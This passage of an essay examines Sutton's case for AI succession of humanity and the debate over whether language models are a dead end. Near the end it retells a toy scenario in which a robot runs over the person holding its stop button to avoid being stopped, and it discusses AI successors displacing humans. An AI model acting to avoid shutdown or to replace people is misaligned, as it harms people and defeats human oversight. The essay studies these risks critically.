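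Children also wait for their parents to die or step aside before taking over. An heir who murders his father is still a murderer, even if he runs the family business much better. Similarly, a worthy successor that killed eight billion people to make room would have done something terrible, even if it created a wonderful civilisation. Sutton's remark that change should be voluntary suggests that he would agree.

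Consent is harder to define. If people gradually chose to upload themselves, or to have fewer children, until no biological humans were left, nobody would obviously have been wronged. A referendum would be enough for some smaller changes, such as letting AIs run the railways. But if a majority agreed to be killed, that wouldn't count as consent for a minority that wanted to live.

### The best case for a successor

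The case for succession is quite strong if its defenders drop the claim that intelligence guarantees worth. As Shapira grants, what a mind is made of doesn't determine how much it matters. It also isn't obvious that humans with their present values should rule forever. If the people of 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, slavery might never have ended. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession*, a reader argues that anyone who says what makes a future valuable must admit that something other than humans might have more of it. The reader also says that many versions of succession are obviously bad, and that people should think very carefully before doing anything irreversible.

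Some defenders add that succession is unavoidable. A comment on another LessWrong post, *Varieties of doom*, summarizes the view that unmodified humans can't compete, so something will succeed them and they can only choose what it is. This assumes that nobody can stop the competition, which is far from certain.

The case for a worthy successor is a reason to build one eventually, but hardly a reason to hurry. If a good successor's civilisation would last a billion years, waiting a century to build it would use up one ten-millionth of that time. If the wait raised the chance of a good successor by just one percentage point, the expected gain would be ten million years, or 100,000 times the time lost. The result would be different if waiting brought large dangers of its own, such as a nuclear war that left nobody to build anything. People alive today might also lose cures that a superintelligence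 would have found, which matters enormously to them. But Sutton asks people to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe, and on that scale a hundred-year pause is very short.

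## Whether large language models are a dead end

How much time people have to debate succession depends partly on whether today's AI can lead to superintelligence. Sutton thinks language models are the wrong starting point, while Shapira has said in other conversations that they are on course to overtake the human brain. Sutton's case against language models falls within his own field and is much stronger than his case for welcoming succession.

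### What Sutton thinks is missing

Sutton's main complaint is that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He uses "world model" to mean something that lets a system foresee the results of its own actions. Patel objected that nobody could predict trillions of words of text without a good model of the world. Sutton replied that language models only mimic people, and that the people are the ones who have the model.

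Predicting what people write overlaps with predicting what happens, because people write down what happens. A system can't reliably predict the next line of a story about a dropped wine glass unless it has learned that glasses break. But a system that only reads never finds out what would have happened if it had acted. In his 4 October follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) conceded that language models aren't specifically trained to predict the effects of their own actions. But since they can explain biology and history so well, he thought it odd to deny that they have a world model because of how they acquired it.

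Sutton also denies that language models have goals. When Patel suggested that predicting the next word was one, Sutton answered that a goal has to involve changing the world, and a predictor has no influence on the text that arrives. He argued that without a goal, no reply is right or wrong, so there is no ground truth against which the system's mistakes could be identified. For the same reason, he rejects the popular idea that human text gives AI a useful "prior", a set of starting beliefs for experience to correct.

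This is a fair description of a model trained only on existing text. It fits much less well once developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as whether a computer program runs. When Patel mentioned gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that a system looking for a proof has a goal. He called mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

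The complaint that language models don't learn during use is harder to answer. Developers train the weights, the network's adjustable settings, and then freeze them. Sutton believes the world is so much more complex than any mind that nobody can teach a system everything in advance, which he calls the big world hypothesis. For example, a new employee becomes useful by learning what their particular clients like, and no training set contains that. Khurram Javed, Sutton's partner at Oak Lab, gave Sequoia Capital the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

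A language model can keep notes in its context window, the text it can process at once. Patel thinks this already resembles human learning and might be extended further. Javed replies that new context changes the model's input but not its stored knowledge.

Sutton's remaining worry is that human text will run out. Companies now generate artificial training data, which he considers a big mistake because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. Javed added that somebody must decide which artificial data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who knew what the right data looked like, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

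### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay describes a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, but they later lose to people who use search and learning, general methods that keep improving as computers get faster. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook programs that relied on human ideas about strategy.

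Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models illustrate his "bitter lesson" in two ways. They improved so much because they let developers use far more computing power than before. But they get their knowledge from text written by people, and he expects that to hold them back once the text runs short.

The Go programs show how this might happen. AlphaGo first learned from human games, while its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing itself and was stronger. Patel accepts that something similar will probably happen to language models one day, but he points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman and AlphaZero used much more computing power. He borrows OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, which is limited in supply but was needed to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels.

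Sutton grants that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add experience later. He says this has always turned out badly in practice because people get locked in to the human-knowledge approach, though he admits that this explanation is speculation. He also tells Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one period and needn't hold for the next seventy years. The lesson is therefore a good reason to bet on a successor to language models, but it only weakly supports the claim that language models can't help produce one.

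In 2026 Javed took a still milder position, telling Sequoia Capital that developers can train as much as they like beforehand and that his big disagreement is with stopping there. This is very close to what Patel had been arguing.

### Is imitation a kind of reinforcement learning?

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that supervised learning, in which a learner copies correct examples, doesn't occur in nature. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but can't show her how to move her tongue to say it. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed about the seals but called such learning a small thing on top of trial and error, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost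 all the way to understanding human intelligence. Even if that's true, copied knowledge helped humans put tigers in zoos, so it matters a great deal to anyone worried about who ends up in charge.

In his follow-up, Patel argued that imitation learning and reinforcement learning aren't fundamentally different. He described imitation learning as reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token (a word or piece of a word). The model predicts the next token and gets a reward for predicting well.

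This can be checked. Suppose a person wrote the token *y*, and the model gave *y* a probability of p(y). The model picks a token at random according to its probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it picks *y* and 0 if it picks anything else. Its expected reward is therefore p(y). A policy-gradient method changes the weights in whatever direction raises that reward fastest, which mathematicians write as ∇p(y), and by a standard rule of calculus

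∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y)

Ordinary training on text follows ∇log p(y). Both methods therefore push the weights in the same direction, but the RL push is smaller by a factor of p(y). If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the RL push is a tenth as large, and at 0.001 it is a thousandth as large. It is smaller because an RL learner gets no reward until it happens to produce the right answer, while a model trained on text is shown the answer every time.

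Over many examples, the difference in size also changes what the model learns. Suppose people follow "see you" with "tomorrow" 60% of the time and "soon" 40% of the time. The RL learner does best by always guessing "tomorrow", which is right 60% of the time. Ordinary training aims to copy the human proportions, even though a model that did so would match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Patel is right about each step, but over many steps only the imitator comes to resemble people, because the RL learner is rewarded just for guessing correctly.

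Sutton had already rejected the idea when Patel raised it in the interview. He said that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. The reward in Patel's version measures agreement with a text, and no result in the world affects it. The model's guess doesn't affect the next token it sees, since the text continues as the person wrote it. In an episode one token long, nothing comes later, so the γV(s′) in Sutton's learning rule, the value of what follows, is zero. This removes the problem he spent his career on, which is how to learn from rewards that arrive late. Calling this reinforcement learning is technically correct, but it leaves out most of what makes the subject interesting.

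Patel's better argument is that imitation makes later learning from results possible. If a system that types at random had a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem, it would need about a billion attempts to get its first reward, but only about ten if training on human work raised the chance to one in ten. Patel says that nobody knows how to train a system from scratch to do what language models now do in mathematics and programming, which seems to me the strongest point against calling them a "dead end".

 

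He concedes that reinforcement learning on final results is slow. A pass-or-fail mark provides at most one bit of information about an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. People learn more than that from a day's work.

### Shapira's view of language models

On 7 November 2025, according to Doom Debates, Shapira debated Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on whether AGI is decades away. They discussed AI's need for large numbers of examples, and whether an AI could prove from scratch Cantor's theorem that some infinities are larger than others. On 17 December he debated Devin Elliot, a software engineer who thinks that language models are reaching their limits and rely on outside software to appear intelligent. Shapira argued that the models already reason without that software. He expected superintelligence in a decade, while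 Elliot expected it in a thousand years.

Shapira went further in early 2026, telling the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* that language models seemed to be "swallowing the entire power of the human brain". Shapira has programmed since he was ten and now hardly looks at his own code, because an AI can understand and change it faster than he can. When Byrnes said that language models struggle with anything truly new, Shapira replied that very little of what people do in a typical year is new in that sense.

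Byrnes notes that humans started with no textbooks and invented language, science and the world economy. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new training data, would do anything similar. They could have a new idea, but they would have to keep it in the context window, and he doesn't think they could develop a whole field there, with each idea building on the last.

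Shapira suggested a patch in which another program monitors the AI, takes notes and starts a new training run every few days. The programming tool Cursor does something similar, updating its autocomplete model from its users' behaviour, according to Javed. But Cursor needs a large batch of data from many people, because a model that learns from one example at a time tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shapira's patch may be enough for most jobs, but nobody has shown that it can replace what a person learns in a year at work.

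Shapira also agreed with Byrnes that a different kind of AI would probably come later. He compared language models to aeroplanes, which are extremely useful but need air to push against, and the later systems to rockets, which can go anywhere. So he and Sutton both expect something beyond today's models. They differ on how far language models will get first, and Shapira expects them to put huge numbers of people out of work.

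### The evidence of 2026

So far, the evidence has supported Shapira's forecast much better than the expectation that language models would stall. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In early 2026 Shapira told Byrnes that METR's charts showed a horizon of several hours, perhaps even fourteen, though he wouldn't take the higher figure literally because the models were starting to become too capable for the test. He admitted that he had expected language models to reach a firmer limit.

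These are largely software tasks, however, and Byrnes warned against judging language models by their programming, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training material and put particular effort into code. A model can also finish a task of many hours without learning anything it will retain the next week. A rising time horizon is therefore good evidence that language models can do more of people's work, but weaker evidence that they can learn on the job.

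AI has also solved open problems in mathematics. When a guest on another episode said that AI can't produce novel innovations, Shapira linked in the show notes to OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

These systems now clearly do more than repeat what people have written. But Sutton had treated mathematics as a special case a year earlier, and he repeated the point to Sequoia Capital in 2026. He said that in Go and in mathematics, the system knows in advance what each move does. He doesn't see a system that learns for itself how some part of the world works and then plans with what it has learned.

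Byrnes described a test that would come closer to that. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and published none of it, an AI would be worse at using it than he would. If the AI did well, it couldn't be because it had read about the language.

Success on familiar kinds of problem is harder to interpret. Sutton complained to Patel that developers train language models on so much text that it is hard to know why a model gets something right. Although Olympiad problems are supposed to be original, Byrnes pointed out that people have published tens of thousands of them and that only a limited number of techniques solve them. A model that has studied all those solutions can work through nearly any new Olympiad problem. Studying published solutions can't fully explain the disproof of the Erdős conjecture, since nobody had published one, but the model may still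 have combined techniques it had read about.

More fundamentally, these successes don't show which man is right, because the systems behind them are language models that developers trained further with reinforcement learning (RL). Shapira can credit the language model, and Sutton can credit the RL. Byrnes mentioned research that tried to separate the two contributions. It found that an RL-trained model's first answer usually appears somewhere in a thousand attempts by the same model before that training. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, far less than the model learned from text. That suggests most of the models' ability comes from imitation, but Byrnes warned that the research came from outside the big laboratories and might not reflect their best methods.

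Sutton also never gave a date by which language models would fail. He predicts that something better will replace them, and that could still happen after they prove a hundred more theorems. It would be much stronger evidence against him if a language model spent a year in a new job, learned it as a person would and forgot nothing important. Shapira's forecast is easier to test, since a few years of flat time horizons would be strong evidence against it.

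### Oak Lab

Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 for Oak Lab, where he is trying to build a replacement for large language models. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are an amazing scientific breakthrough, but that fluent language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Although that figure isn't a measurement and his company depends on the other three-quarters, a quarter of intelligence is a lot for a dead-end approach to have achieved.

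Oak Lab's first target is catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls totally curable. In the learning rule given earlier, α sets the size of each correction. He wants every weight in the network to have its own α, which the system learns to adjust. When a new example arrived, a few weights would then change quickly while most barely moved, so old knowledge would survive. He also wants to keep adding units with random weights, because a network gradually loses its initial variety as it trains, and with it the ability to learn. He and his colleagues published a method for this, continual backpropagation, in *Nature*.

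Javed doesn't think anyone could simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. But he said a developer could use them to train a new foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose network behind today's chatbots. Sutton hopes for a new generation of continual learning within a couple of years. If it works, the result may be a language model that keeps learning, and both sides could reasonably say they had been right.

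### Later, but not safer

If Sutton is right, the danger Shapira fears will probably come later and from a different kind of system. Byrnes agrees with Sutton about the limits of language models, but puts his P(doom) at 90%, compared with Shapira's 50%. He thinks today's models are fairly nice because they mostly do what people in their training data did, whereas a system that learns from results does whatever gets the result.

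Shapira illustrated this with a toy model from the investor Jaan Tallinn. A robot has to push boxes to a finishing point while a person holds a button that can stop it. The robot searches for the plan with the highest score, and running over the person scores better because nobody can then stop it. Like the paperclip maker, the robot needs no malice to do this. People also learn from results and most aren't ruthless, so a solution probably exists. Byrnes is trying to find it by studying how the brain makes people care about one another, but he hasn't found it yet.

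After the delay, the next kind of AI might also arrive with less warning. Byrnes argues that progress towards it needn't improve today's chatbots, so hardly anyone would notice. He expects it to go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two, perhaps less. People who had spent years getting used to friendly chatbots would have little time to learn that the new systems were different.

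The delay could also be short. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors along the lines Sutton recommends. If he is right, language models could be a dead end in Sutton's sense and still hasten the danger by inventing the systems that replace them.
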